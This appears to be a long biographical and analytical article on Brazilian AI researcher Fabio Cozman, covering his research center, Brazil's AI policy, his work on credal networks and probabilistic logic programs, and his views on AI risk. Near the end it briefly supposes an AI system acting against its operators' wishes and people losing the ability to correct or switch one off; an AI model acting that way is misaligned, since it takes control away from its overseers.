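# Fabio Cozman on AI risk and regulation in Brazil

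## Fabio Cozman and the Center for Artificial Intelligence

Fabio Gagliardi Cozman is a Brazilian engineer and artificial intelligence researcher. He is a full professor at the Escola Politécnica, the engineering school of the University of São Paulo (USP), and directs the Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), which USP opened in 2020 with funding from IBM and FAPESP, São Paulo state's public research funding agency. The risks he names are near-term. In a radio interview published by Jornal da USP as *A sociedade precisa se preparar para usar a IA como uma revolução* (2023), he spoke of programs that might intrude on private data, make decisions without telling anyone, give inaccurate medical opinions or automate too much work. He still wants Brazilians to treat the technology as a "positive revolution" and learn to use it. He told *Revista .br* (2025), the magazine of Brazil's internet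 coordinating committee, CGI.br, that Congress can discuss regulation calmly and without much urgency.

Cozman took a degree in electrical engineering at USP in 1989 and a master's in mechanical engineering there in 1991, according to FAPESP's *Fabio Gagliardi Cozman*. In 1997 he finished a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and returned directly to USP, where he had taught as a junior lecturer. He holds a chair in mechatronics, the branch of engineering that combines mechanics, electronics and computing, but his research is on machine learning and how programs can represent knowledge and uncertainty. According to a biography at UFMG, the Federal University of Minas Gerais, he has also been an editor of three journals in the field and coordinated the AI committee of the Brazilian Computer Society.

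Cozman still appears to direct C4AI. The center's website lists him as director, with Claudio Pinhanez of IBM as his deputy, but the page is undated. The latest dated confirmation is in CGI.br's magazine, from May 2025. CIAAM's *Our Team* also lists him as director of the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CIAAM), which USP created in November 2023 and which answers directly to the rector. CIAAM mostly provides the university's many AI groups with shared computers, courses and a place to meet, rather than paying for research.

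### How C4AI works

The idea of a single center came from the researchers. In a 2025 interview that Costa (2025) quotes, Cozman said the first attempt to bring USP's AI community together was in 2017. The next year, a census by the rector's office found more than 100 groups at the university interested in AI. At the end of 2018, FAPESP and IBM invited bids for an AI research center, and USP won with a proposal that named Cozman as principal investigator. The center opened on 13 October 2020 (*Center for Artificial Intelligence*, Pesquisa FAPESP, 2021).

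Announcements of the center's funding give different figures. The original call offered US$1 million a year, half from each sponsor, for five years with a possible five more, according to ABES, the Brazilian software industry association. When USP won, the announced figure was "up to US$ 20 million" over at most ten years. That is double what the sponsors had offered, and the difference is presumably the university's own share. When the center opened, ABES reported annual contributions of R$2 million each from FAPESP and IBM, and R$4 million from USP for buildings, laboratories and staff.

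IBM therefore supplied a quarter of the planned budget, and it supplies the deputy director. Readers of Cozman's views on regulating AI companies should know about this interest, though nothing suggests that it shapes those views.

The center's funding after July 2025 is unclear. FAPESP's *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)* gives the center's term as August 2020 to July 2025, and neither that page nor the center's website mentions a renewal.

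C4AI is headquartered at InovaUSP, a research building on the main campus in the city of São Paulo, and has a second large site at the mathematics and computing institute in São Carlos. FAPESP also lists space on the Ribeirão Preto and Piracicaba campuses, and three partner institutions outside USP. The center's stated mission is to do advanced research, spread and debate the results, train people and pass the technology on to society. Cozman told CGI.br that, in practice, passing on the technology means publishing papers and releasing data and programs that anyone may use. IBM is the standing industrial partner. Other companies usually come to the researchers with a problem, and the university then tends to draw up a separate agreement outside C4AI. The center's industry and society committee had 17 member organizations after a year, including the oil company Petrobras and the state-controlled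 Banco do Brasil, according to Swissnex, a Swiss science network.

FAPESP divides the research into four lines:

- tools and data for Portuguese and for Brazil's indigenous languages;
- forecasting of climate and oceans, with methods that combine machine learning and physics;
- conversational programs that draw on explicitly represented knowledge as well as on learned patterns;
- studies of the state of AI and its effects on society.

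Cozman leads the third line with Sarajane Marques Peres, according to C4AI's *KEML*. Some of the results are practical. One system improved the accuracy of forecasts for shipping by 20%, and the Port of Santos has been testing it. Another combines several databases to find the parts of a city where people are at risk of going hungry.

The best example of the center's output is probably the Carolina corpus, a collection of texts in Brazilian Portuguese used mainly to train language models. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it produces new text by repeating such predictions. Its abilities depend heavily on the text it was trained on, and there is much less carefully prepared text in Portuguese than in English.

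C4AI released the first version of Carolina in March 2022. It held 7.5 gigabytes of text, or about 1.7 million documents and 653.3 million words, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *ChatGPT ushers in a new era in human-computer interaction*. The corpus may well be larger now. The same article put ChatGPT's training text at an estimated 570 gigabytes, 76 times as much, so Carolina alone could not have produced a Brazilian rival. Carolina is still useful because every text in it has a free license and a full record of where it came from and who wrote it, so researchers can use it without legal worries and can check what a model has learned from. FAPESP later paid for computers to run a public web portal for such language resources, under a grant that ran from June 2023 to May 2026. FAPESP's *EMU Collection Infrastructure* names Cozman as an associated researcher.

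### Brazil's position

Most of what Cozman says in public is about Brazil's capacity to do AI at all, and he usually starts with a ranking. In November 2023 he put the country "more or less" between 15th and 20th in the world for academic output. He placed the United States, China and India first, followed by richer countries such as Japan, Australia and several in Europe, and then a group with Brazil, Turkey and Iran. He added that Brazil had dropped a few places from earlier years. *Innovations et défis de l'intelligence artificielle au Brésil* (Calvi, 2024) introduces an interview with the French magazine ActuIA in which he gave the same range, and he gave it again to CGI.br in May 2025. Both times he credited the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that compiles such statistics, and in 2025 he warned that the data are only approximate.

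CIAAM's *Boosting innovation in Artificial Intelligence* puts Brazil between 12th and 18th in AI publications over the past decade, crediting FAPESP and the OECD. The data are too rough for a gap of two or three places to matter. But Cozman directs CIAAM, so this is hardly an independent check on his figure, and a ten-year range can't show whether Brazil is slipping. The decline is plausible given his explanation that other countries have sped up. He said the number of AI doctoral students in the United States had tripled in ten years, and a country can publish more every year and still fall behind competitors growing that fast. In 2025 he did not mention a decline and thought Brazil could get into the top ten or fifteen with some well-organized support.

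Counting papers is also a poor way to judge who builds the systems people use. Giordano Cabral, a professor in the northeastern state of Pernambuco who joined Cozman in the ActuIA interview, pointed out that the most significant work in AI happens in large companies outside Brazil.

Cozman's most frequent complaint is the shortage of trained people. In 2023 he called for better education for those who don't know the technology and retraining for those who need it. In 2024 he called the shortage glaring. In 2025 he said that Brazil had too few professionals who know how to improve a business or an industrial process with AI, or how to develop new techniques. He wanted universities to work out "with a certain urgency" what to teach and which tools to allow. In the same interview he saw no great urgency about regulation, which suggests that training is a higher priority for him.

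Cozman told ActuIA that the departure of AI specialists from Brazil had accelerated in recent years, though he gave no figures. He sees some benefit in it, because Brazilians abroad carry ideas back and forth. His remedy is again to train more people. He argues that enough of them would start companies, and that the successful companies would keep other good professionals in Brazil.

Cabral sees the problem differently, which casts some doubt on this remedy. He counts talent as Brazil's main resource and thinks the weaknesses are infrastructure, incentives and links to the market. The university in Recife, the capital of Pernambuco, was already training people to an international standard in the 1990s, but there were no local employers to hire them. CESAR, an institute that brought in sophisticated projects and clients, helped, as did a later technology park that now has more than 400 companies.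 If that is the right lesson, training more people without creating jobs for them just supplies foreign employers. Cabral chairs CESAR's board, so he has a reason to tell the story this way, but the order of events in Recife seems to support creating jobs first. Cozman could reply that Brazil no longer lacks employers to the same degree. He described a race for the best people inside the country, and where employers already compete for staff, more graduates are needed.

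Cozman and Cabral agree about investment. Cozman said in 2024 that Brazil had relatively little investment in lasting AI capacity and no strategy with clear resources behind it. He complained that there was a lot of discussion about how to regulate AI and little about how to develop it locally. Cabral called the government's efforts timid and too thinly spread. Cozman did see a fair amount of private research at banks, hospitals and Petrobras, some of it supported by a tax break for companies that invest in research.

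Cozman does not think Brazil has to match the spending of the richest companies. When CGI.br asked him about DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had built a competitive language model with fewer resources, he took it as evidence that a country like Brazil could get good results from good ideas and a reasonable investment. But he was careful about the word "cheap", because DeepSeek had still used equipment worth millions of dollars and spent millions more to run it.

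Cozman argues that Brazil should do its own development work even though it can use foreign tools. Most countries use the same basic tools, he says, and somebody has to adapt them. In 2023 he cited language software from abroad that could not handle Brazilian accents and did not support indigenous languages. In 2025 he said that English and Chinese have large sets of annotated text and tools for filtering out unsuitable material, while Portuguese has received less attention and the indigenous languages the least. This is the strongest part of his case, because a foreign company has little commercial reason to serve a language with few speakers, and a center with a few million reais a year can do the work.

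### The national plan

The ActuIA interview appeared on 11 July 2024. In the same month, the science ministry gave the president's office the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), which addressed the complaint about strategy. CGI.br lists five aims for the plan, three of which closely match Cozman's list: to train and retrain people on a large scale, to develop advanced language models in Portuguese with national data that reflect the country's linguistic diversity, and to acquire one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. The other two are to improve Brazilians' lives through AI and to give Brazil a leading role abroad, and none of the five concerns the researchers who leave.

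Cozman welcomed the plan in May 2025, saying that it already touched on several significant points and that its initiatives would be a valuable step if carried out. He again asked for more emphasis on training at every level of education.

Brazil has made progress since his complaint, though it is hard to say how much of it the plan caused. By May 2025 the country had 11 AI centers at its universities under an agreement between the science ministry, CGI.br and FAPESP. At a hearing summarized by Câmara dos Deputados, a speaker counted 42 public bodies that use AI, with 117 systems in operation, and ranked Brazil first in Latin America but 36th in the world for readiness to use AI in government. In January 2026 a statement in Jornal da USP called Jairu, a new computing cluster at CIAAM, the largest of its type in Latin America. Cozman's university now has the sort of equipment that he and Cabral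 had complained was missing, but the supply of people who can use it will take longer to change.

### The public record

A small body of material, nearly all of it in Portuguese, records Cozman's views on risk and policy. The radio interview of November 2023 survives mostly as a journalist's paraphrase. He gave the long ActuIA interview of July 2024 in Portuguese, and it appeared in French. Two more interviews followed in 2025, with Jornal da USP in April and CGI.br in May. The slides of one talk, *Invernos e Verões da Inteligência Artificial*, are also public. C4AI's *Events History* lists other talks and debates between 2019 and 2023, including one in 2021 on Brazil's national AI strategy.

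Much of Cozman's written work has co-authors. *This hot AI summer will impact Brazil's democracy* (Oliveira, Cozman and Veiga, 2023) is a short piece he wrote for an international journal with a law professor and a political scientist. *O futuro da pesquisa em inteligência artificial* (Costa and Cozman, 2024) is about where research is heading, and *A big challenge* (Cozman, Peres and colleagues, 2024) is about the control of language models. He also edited an open-access book on trends in AI with two colleagues. A sentence in a joint article is weaker evidence of his own opinion than an answer he gave in an interview, because it shows only that he was willing to sign it. His latest known interview is from May 2025, so his views on the much stronger systems of 2026 are not on record.

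## Research on uncertain reasoning and his view of language models

Cozman studies what a program should conclude when the probabilities it needs are only partly known. He does much of this work with Denis Mauá, a computer scientist at USP's Institute of Mathematics and Statistics. The research helps explain his view of language models, because he thinks they lack explicit knowledge and logical reasoning, both of which he studies.

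Mauá and Cozman (2021), in *30 Years of Credal Networks*, illustrate the problem with an American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". The experts behind it, when asked for a number, could only put the probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A program limited to single probabilities would probably output 0.5, and a reader couldn't tell that guess from a carefully measured 0.5.

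An assumption made for convenience can also change the answer. *Credal Networks*, a set of tutorial slides by Cozman and Mauá (2020), illustrates this with the old puzzle of three prisoners, exactly one of whom will be executed. The first prisoner's chance of execution is 1/3. A guard who knows the outcome then tells him that the second prisoner will go free. If the guard tosses a fair coin whenever he could truthfully name either of the other two as going free, the first prisoner's chance of execution is still 1/3. If nobody knows how the guard chooses, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

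### Credal networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on each other, together with their probabilities. Each quantity, or variable, is a node, and arrows run to it from its "parents", the variables that directly influence it. The arrows never form a loop. Once the values of its parents are known, a variable is independent of everything else except its own descendants. In the Yugoslav case, an assassination might cause a change of regime, which might affect the Soviet decision to invade. If we already know that the regime has changed, learning about the assassination doesn't change the probability that the Soviets will decide to invade.

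This makes a big problem manageable. To get the probability of a complete scenario, the program multiplies together the probability of each variable's value given the values of its parents.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions for the same variable. The lower probability of an event is its smallest probability under any distribution in the set, and the upper probability is its largest. For a variable with only two values, the set is usually an interval of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8. A credal network is a Bayesian network with credal sets in place of exact probabilities. Such networks first appeared around 1990, and Cozman's *Credal networks* (2000) set out what he called a complete theory of them.

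Suppose that A is a fault in a machine and B is an alarm. An engineer puts the probability of a fault between 0.2 and 0.4. If there is a fault, the alarm sounds with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9, and if there isn't, with a probability of 0.1 to 0.2. The alarm can sound in two ways, so we add them up:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Raising any of the three uncertain numbers raises P(B). Their lowest values therefore give the lower bound, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, and their highest values give the upper bound, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

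Now suppose that the alarm sounds. The probability of a fault is the share of P(B) that comes from real faults:

P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) / P(B)

A higher rate of false alarms lowers the probability of a fault here, so the lower bound uses the highest rate and is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.16), or about 0.47. The upper bound uses the lowest rate and is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86.

Dividing one interval by another doesn't give the right answer. The top of the range for "fault and alarm" is 0.36 and the bottom of the range for "alarm" is 0.22, and 0.36 / 0.22 is 1.64, which is not a probability. The two figures come from different distributions that can't both be true. A program has to work out the answer for whole distributions before comparing the answers.

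The interval for the probability of a fault is 0.2 wide before the alarm and 0.39 wide after it. The alarm makes a fault more likely, but it also makes the probability less precise, because the probability now depends on three imprecise numbers instead of one. A Bayesian network that used the midpoint of each interval would give 0.70, without showing that the true probability might be below one half.

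How to act on such an answer is less clear. *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) reviews several rules for choosing. One accepts any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. If the aim is just to guess correctly whether there is a fault, that rule accepts both guesses, since the probability of a fault could be above or below one half. A more decisive rule picks the option with the better worst case. Here it picks "fault", which is right with a probability of at least 0.47, compared with at least 0.14 for "no fault". The first rule reflects the evidence more faithfully, but because it accepts both guesses, someone still has to decide whether to stop the machine.

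The bigger practical difficulty is computing time. Mauá and Cozman prove that the bounds always lie at some combination of the extreme points of the credal sets, which in the example are the ends of the intervals. Three intervals have only eight combinations, but a two-valued variable with two such parents needs four intervals. Twenty of these variables need 80 intervals, which have more than 10^24 combinations. Each combination is a Bayesian network, and the sum needed to answer a question about it can also grow exponentially.

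Complexity theory makes this more precise. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. PP is a class of problems that amount to counting, such as deciding whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities turn out a certain way. Deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds some threshold is already "PP-complete", meaning it is as hard as anything in PP. The same question about an upper probability in a credal network is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines the two. The program has to search for the best candidate and solve a counting problem to judge each one.

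An algorithm called 2U quickly computes exact bounds if every variable has two values and no two variables are connected by more than one path. Computing exact bounds becomes NP-hard if variables can have a third value, even in networks shaped like simple trees. Good approximations are possible for larger networks if the connections are sparse and the variables have few values.

### Probabilistic answer set programming

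Credal networks give imprecise results because the probabilities in them are imprecise. Cozman and Mauá have also worked on programs in which every probability is exact but the results are still imprecise, because the rules leave some outcomes undetermined.

In answer set programming, the user writes down rules that describe a problem and a solver looks for solutions. The solutions are called stable models. As Cozman and Mauá (2020), in *The joy of Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, explain, a stable model is a set of assumptions that the rules reproduce once somebody has made them. The probabilistic version adds facts that hold with a given probability. Here is a small program:

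```
0.3 :: rain.
umbrella :- rain, not coat.
coat :- rain, not umbrella.
```

The first line gives rain a probability of 0.3. The second means "take an umbrella if it rains and you have no reason to think you are taking a coat", and the third swaps the coat and the umbrella.

With a probability of 0.7 it stays dry, and the only stable model has neither an umbrella nor a coat. With a probability of 0.3 it rains, and there are two stable models, one with only an umbrella and one with only a coat. If we assume an umbrella and no coat, the second line produces the umbrella and the third produces nothing, which matches the assumption. The same reasoning works for a coat and no umbrella. We can't assume both, because each blocks the rule for the other, and we can't assume neither, because both rules would then apply.

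The program doesn't specify how to divide the 0.3 between them. All of it might go to the umbrella, or none of it, so P(umbrella) lies between 0 and 0.3. But each model includes one or the other, so P(umbrella or coat) is exactly 0.3. If we learn that it is raining, the interval for the umbrella becomes 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance.

This way of reading a program is called the "credal semantics". It goes back to the computer scientist Thomas Lukasiewicz, as Cozman and Mauá acknowledge in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017). They named it and complained that nobody had adopted it. In their example, which has the same form as the umbrella program, Dilbert is a man with a probability of 0.9, and a man is either single or a husband.

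Other ways to handle the tie are to split the probability evenly, which gives the umbrella 0.15, or to use the well-founded semantics, which leaves the umbrella "undefined" with a probability of 0.3. An even split is convenient, but like the guard's fair coin, it has no support in the program. The interval also has a useful meaning. In *The Joy of Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, a 2019 conference poster, Cozman suggests treating its bounds as exact answers to the right questions. On that reading, 0.3 is the probability that I will be able to choose an umbrella, and the lower bound of 0 is the probability that I will have to take one.

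Reasoning with these programs can again take a lot of computing time. In their 2017 paper, Cozman and Mauá show that inference in simple programs, with no variables and no circular rules, is as hard as in Bayesian networks, that is, PP-complete. Circular rules such as those for the umbrella and the coat can raise the complexity to PP^(NP^NP). Roughly, solving such a problem means counting over all the ways the chance facts might turn out and, for each of them, solving a hard puzzle about which stable models exist. Their 2020 paper shows that the language can, in essence, express every problem in that class, so the difficulty is partly a consequence of how much the language can express.

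Some programs have no stable model. The standard example is the barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. If he shaves himself, he doesn't, and if he doesn't, he does. People can introduce a contradiction like this by writing rules carelessly, and it leaves the whole program without an answer. Mauá, Cozman and Garces (2024), in *Probabilistic Logic Programming under the L-Stable Semantics*, study a semantics that leaves as few statements as possible undefined and so can still give answers about the rest.

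### Adding neural networks

Rules can be applied to a picture or a sentence only after it has been turned into facts. The dPASP system, which Geh, Gonçalves and colleagues built with Cozman and Mauá and described in *dPASP* (2023), uses a neural network to do this. Given an image, the network returns a probability for each possible reading, and the program uses these as its probabilistic facts. When the program gets an answer wrong during training, dPASP calculates how the network's internal settings should change to make the right answer more likely.

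The main test was to add two handwritten digits. The system received pairs of images and their correct sum, but not the digit in each image. A sum of 9 could come from 0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on, so a single example gives little information about the digits. Given many examples and a rule defining the sum as the first digit plus the second, the network can learn to recognize individual digits.

A plain neural network that tried to predict the sum directly barely reached 50% accuracy, and all the systems that used rules did much better. NeurASP, an earlier rule-based system, learned faster than dPASP at first, but dPASP caught up and took less computing time. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the plain network, because Geh and colleagues gave every system the same short training, and longer training would surely have helped it. The result is good evidence that a correct rule saves a lot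 of data and time, but it doesn't show that a network can't learn to add without one.

A second experiment tested the credal approach on 10,000 images by combining two digit classifiers when nobody knows which is more reliable. Accuracy was 89.73% with an even split of the probability and 89.99% with the credal method, a difference of 26 images. The credal method chose the digit with the highest upper probability, which is the most optimistic way to use an interval, so the result provides little evidence about the value of caution.

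The 2023 version of dPASP was at an early stage. It found exact answers by going through every combination of chance facts, which limited it to programs with few of them. It could learn only when it split probability evenly between stable models. Learning under the credal semantics, the part of the system closest to Cozman's own research, was still an open problem.

### What he expected of language models

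In the interview that Calvi introduced in July 2024, Cozman called language models impressive and doubted that anyone had predicted their success. But he said they often made mistakes and offered no guarantee of being correct. He thought a more refined intelligence would need programs that build internal models of the world and reason about them. Language models would help build those models of the world, but did not seem to him sufficient for sophisticated reasoning, which would require combining machine learning with explicit knowledge and logic. He expected the field to turn to this "in a few years", once language models no longer took up almost all of its attention.

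He has a professional interest in that forecast, since it predicts a revival of his own kind of research. He is more open-minded in the article he wrote with Anna Reali Costa, a computer engineering professor at USP. Costa and Cozman divide AI researchers into "neats", who want formal analysis and guarantees, and "scruffies", who combine whatever works. They admit that the scruffies have been winning. They write that it is an open question whether a very large language model would show deeper intelligence.

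They predicted that models would soon use less energy, be more reliably truthful and connect more easily to auxiliary programs, for example to solve mathematical problems. Further ahead, they thought new designs might learn to reason from text and examples, several models might have to work together in imitation of human society, or the next big advance might require a return to explicit logical rules. They did not choose between these possibilities, but they thought it clear that some combination of neat and scruffy methods would be part of AI's future.

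### Testing the forecast

Later results count against the doubt about sophisticated reasoning. In July 2025, a year after the interview, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which is a gold-medal score. The problems require original proofs, and the models wrote them in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Finding such proofs takes sophisticated reasoning by any reasonable standard.

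Cozman's comments on language models can fairly be defended as a description of the models of 2024. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for correct answers, and the models write out long chains of reasoning before they respond. His forecast is harder to defend, because this improvement looks much more like the first possibility in his article with Costa, systems that learn to reason, than like a return to logical rules written by people.

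His complaint about reliability has held up better. Costa and Cozman pointed out that a language model can't verify whether information is correct and may give conflicting answers to the same question. Better training makes such errors rarer but doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

It is less clear that logic would fix this. A system like dPASP can also make mistakes, because its rules depend on how the neural network classifies an image. If the network classifies a 7 as a 1, the sum will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. These errors support Cozman's call for better models of the world more than his call for logical reasoning.

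The hardest evidence to interpret is the use of Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in the same month as Cozman's interview, wrote its proofs in Lean. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver-medal score on the 2024 Olympiad problems. AlphaProof is a hybrid system of a sort, in which a neural network produced the argument and a program that follows strict logical rules confirmed it. It fits the prediction that language models would connect to auxiliary programs, and it provides the guarantee that Cozman said was missing.

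But Lean only checks a proof after a person or program has found it. Cozman expected logic to be part of the reasoning, as it is in dPASP, where a person writes the rule for addition and the network depends on it. In AlphaProof, the neural network did the creative part. Logic still helped, because the system learned from proofs that Lean had confirmed, but the gold-medal models of 2025 wrote their proofs without Lean. On balance, the Olympiad results support Cozman's view that language models need a good checker to guarantee their answers, but the models needed much less help with reasoning than he expected.

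That kind of checking works only where people can state a question formally. Lean can't check whether a patient has pneumonia, and inaccurate medical opinions are among the dangers that worry Cozman. A doctor would often be better served by a probability range that reflects the real uncertainty, such as 0.47 to 0.86, than by a single figure of 0.70. His research could probably help language models most in such cases, but someone would first have to make it work at a much larger scale than adding two digits.

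## Which AI risks he takes seriously

In interviews, Cozman raises everyday dangers of AI: loss of privacy, bad medical advice and lost jobs. He has also studied how the fear that AI might wipe out humanity spread, but he has given no known public estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is.

### How the fear spread

In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2019), Hugo Neri and Cozman used Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find out when and how the public came to associate AI with risk. Neri, a sociologist and postdoctoral researcher at USP's engineering school, also co-edited the book on trends in AI.

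They relied on the social amplification of risk, a theory that Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. According to *The social amplification of risk on Twitter* (Fellenor, Barnett and colleagues, 2018), early work with the theory tried to explain why experts and lay people see the same risk so differently.

The theory usually starts with an event, such as an accident at a nuclear plant. Few people witness it, so most learn about it from scientists, journalists, officials or friends. Each source picks out some facts, drops others and adds an interpretation, which makes the danger look bigger or smaller. People then act on what they have heard, and may avoid a product, sue somebody or demand new laws. These "secondary effects" can cost far more than the original event. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a standard example. It probably killed nobody, but it turned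 many Americans against nuclear power and led to expensive new rules. The process can also work in reverse, so that people ignore a real danger such as radon gas in their homes.

Social media complicates this, because anyone can now pass on a warning without a journalist. Fellenor and colleagues studied 25,600 tweets about ash dieback, a tree disease that scientists first identified in Britain in 2012. In that case the trees really were sick. The fear of AI is stranger because it didn't start with a disaster.

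Neri and Cozman found that the public image of AI risk was mostly about existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attribute this change to experts who took public positions rather than to disasters. Some accidents with automated systems had already happened by then, and they cite two. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and in August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight unsettled the markets.

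The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the most famous warning of that quarter in December 2014, when he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" in answer to a question about new software that helped him speak (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). In May 2014 he had joined the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell in calling for more research on AI's possible risks (University of Cambridge, 2014). The big change on Twitter came months after that call, so an eminent scientist's signature was presumably not enough by itself. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that tracing how the warning spread would require analyzing the network of people who passed it on.

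Some of these people are hardly experts in AI. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, points out that Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk popularized doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. This objection has less force now, because in May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The Twitter data end in 2018, too early to show how the statement affected public opinion.

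The secondary effects can include legal liability, higher insurance costs and loss of trust in institutions. Neri and Cozman add that these effects can also be good or neutral, and for AI they mention new companies and institutes. They also cite a White House policy initiative as an example of the official responses a fear can trigger.

These findings don't show whether the fear is justified. Showing that people exaggerate the danger, as "amplified" suggests, would require a separate estimate of its size, which the study doesn't provide. Experts can also be right before any disaster happens. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and scientists didn't report the ozone hole until 1985. A study of public opinion in 1975 would have traced that fear to experts too. Any warning about extinction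 has to come before the event, because nobody would survive it.

### Does it crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, which seems plausible if existential risk dominates the public image of AI.

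They divided the participants of each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. The participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how big their impact would be.

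The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests they ran.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
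| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. Only one result, the drop of 0.42 in May, looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. If anything, the February result suggests that a frightening story about AI makes people slightly more worried about AI in general.

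The experiments are good evidence about individual opinions over a few minutes, but weak evidence about institutions. Parliamentary time and newspaper space are limited, so a month of debate about extinction could still displace a month of debate about discrimination, even if every member of parliament remained worried about both.

Participants in all the groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is hard to reconcile with Neri and Cozman's finding, unless what people post about AI differs from what worries them most. That is quite likely, since people are more apt to tweet about the end of the world than about a wrongly rejected loan. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) draws on surveys of about 1,000 people in 2018, the last year of Neri and Cozman's data, and another 1,000 in 2021. It reports constant concern about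 risks such as the dehumanization of services, but the study focused on topics like privacy and cybersecurity, so it was unlikely to detect much fear of extinction.

### The risks he names

Cozman gave his clearest list of AI risks in a radio interview that Jornal da USP published on 22 November 2023. The interview was about a Brazilian Academy of Sciences report on AI, for which 15 scholars had examined the problems and what other countries were doing about them. He described the dangers to privacy and medicine, and the danger of decisions made without telling anyone, as not yet known. He also said excessive automation could affect many kinds of workers.

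In the same interview, Cozman also listed medicine among AI's benefits, describing AI as helping doctors make decisions. His worry therefore seems to be about programs that replace the doctor's judgment, especially when they are wrong. The same system could be a benefit or a risk, depending on whether a doctor checks its answer.

"Decisions without telling anyone" is more ambiguous. It could mean a bank's program that turns down a customer who never learns a machine was involved, or a system that acts on its own, against its operators' wishes. The first reading fits the rest of the list better, but the journalist was paraphrasing, so we can't be sure.

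Cozman can hope that society will use "this tool" as a "positive revolution" and still take the risks seriously. His remedy for the harm to workers is education and retraining, and people are unlikely to sign up for training in something they only fear.

In the same week, Cozman, Oliveira and a third author published the short article on AI and Brazilian democracy, in which they called for balance in the debate about AI and fake news and cautioned against preemptive regulation. In the interview that Calvi introduced in July 2024, Cozman said AI could have a large impact on the labor market, though he saw little hostility to the technology among Brazilians. It was his fellow interviewee, Giordano Cabral, who brought up autonomous weapons and disinformation as a threat to democracy. The interviewer didn't ask about loss of control, and neither man discussed it.

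### Utopias and dystopias

Cozman mentions the larger scenarios only in the slides for his talk on the winters and summers of AI. The slides are undated, but he probably gave the talk in 2023 or early 2024. A copy existed by April 2024, and the slides refer to an AI bill before Congress and to Brazil's falling position in research, which he also discussed in November 2023.

Cozman poses two "big questions". The first is whether it will be possible to create an artificial intelligence. He answers yes, but "not 'human', not 'general', not 'ideal'". The second is whether it will be acceptable to create one. He leaves this open, mentioning ethics, discrimination and the labor market.

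He then sets utopias beside dystopias. In the good future, accuracy and productivity rise, wealth is fairly distributed, and people spend their time on more rewarding activities. He adds that a technology based on education opens up possibilities, and that Brazil has advantages there. The bad futures are:

- a superintelligence, to which a human being is a mosquito;
- a destructive intelligence, through malice or malfunction;
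- loss of control, privacy or human contact;
- changes in the labor market and the loss of humans' comparative advantage.

Cozman gives no probability for any of these scenarios, and listing them does not mean he endorses them. He concludes that there are risks "that must be assessed" but does not say which should come first. The slides are only an outline, and he may have said much more when presenting them.

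"Loss of control" is especially hard to interpret. In debates about existential risk, it means that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. When it appears next to privacy and human contact, it might mean that individuals lose control over their own lives. Glauco Arbix, a sociologist who does research at C4AI, used similar language in *Inteligência artificial na pesquisa científica* (Revista USP, 2024). He wrote of doubts and fears about how much control humanity can and wants to have over new technologies, but the harms he went on to discuss were present ones. In one experiment he cites, five popular chatbots responded differently to questions in African American English and in standard English, which the researchers saw as a sign of covert racism.

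The answer "not 'general'" can also be read in two ways. If Cozman meant that nobody will ever build a system with a broad range of abilities, he regards superintelligence as just a story. If he only meant that AI doesn't have to resemble a human or an ideal reasoner to count as intelligent, the answer has no bearing on superintelligence. The first reading is hard to reconcile with his last dystopia, which would take a very general kind of AI. Strictly speaking, people always keep a comparative advantage in whatever they are least bad at relative to the machines, so he presumably meant that there would be no work left that people do better.

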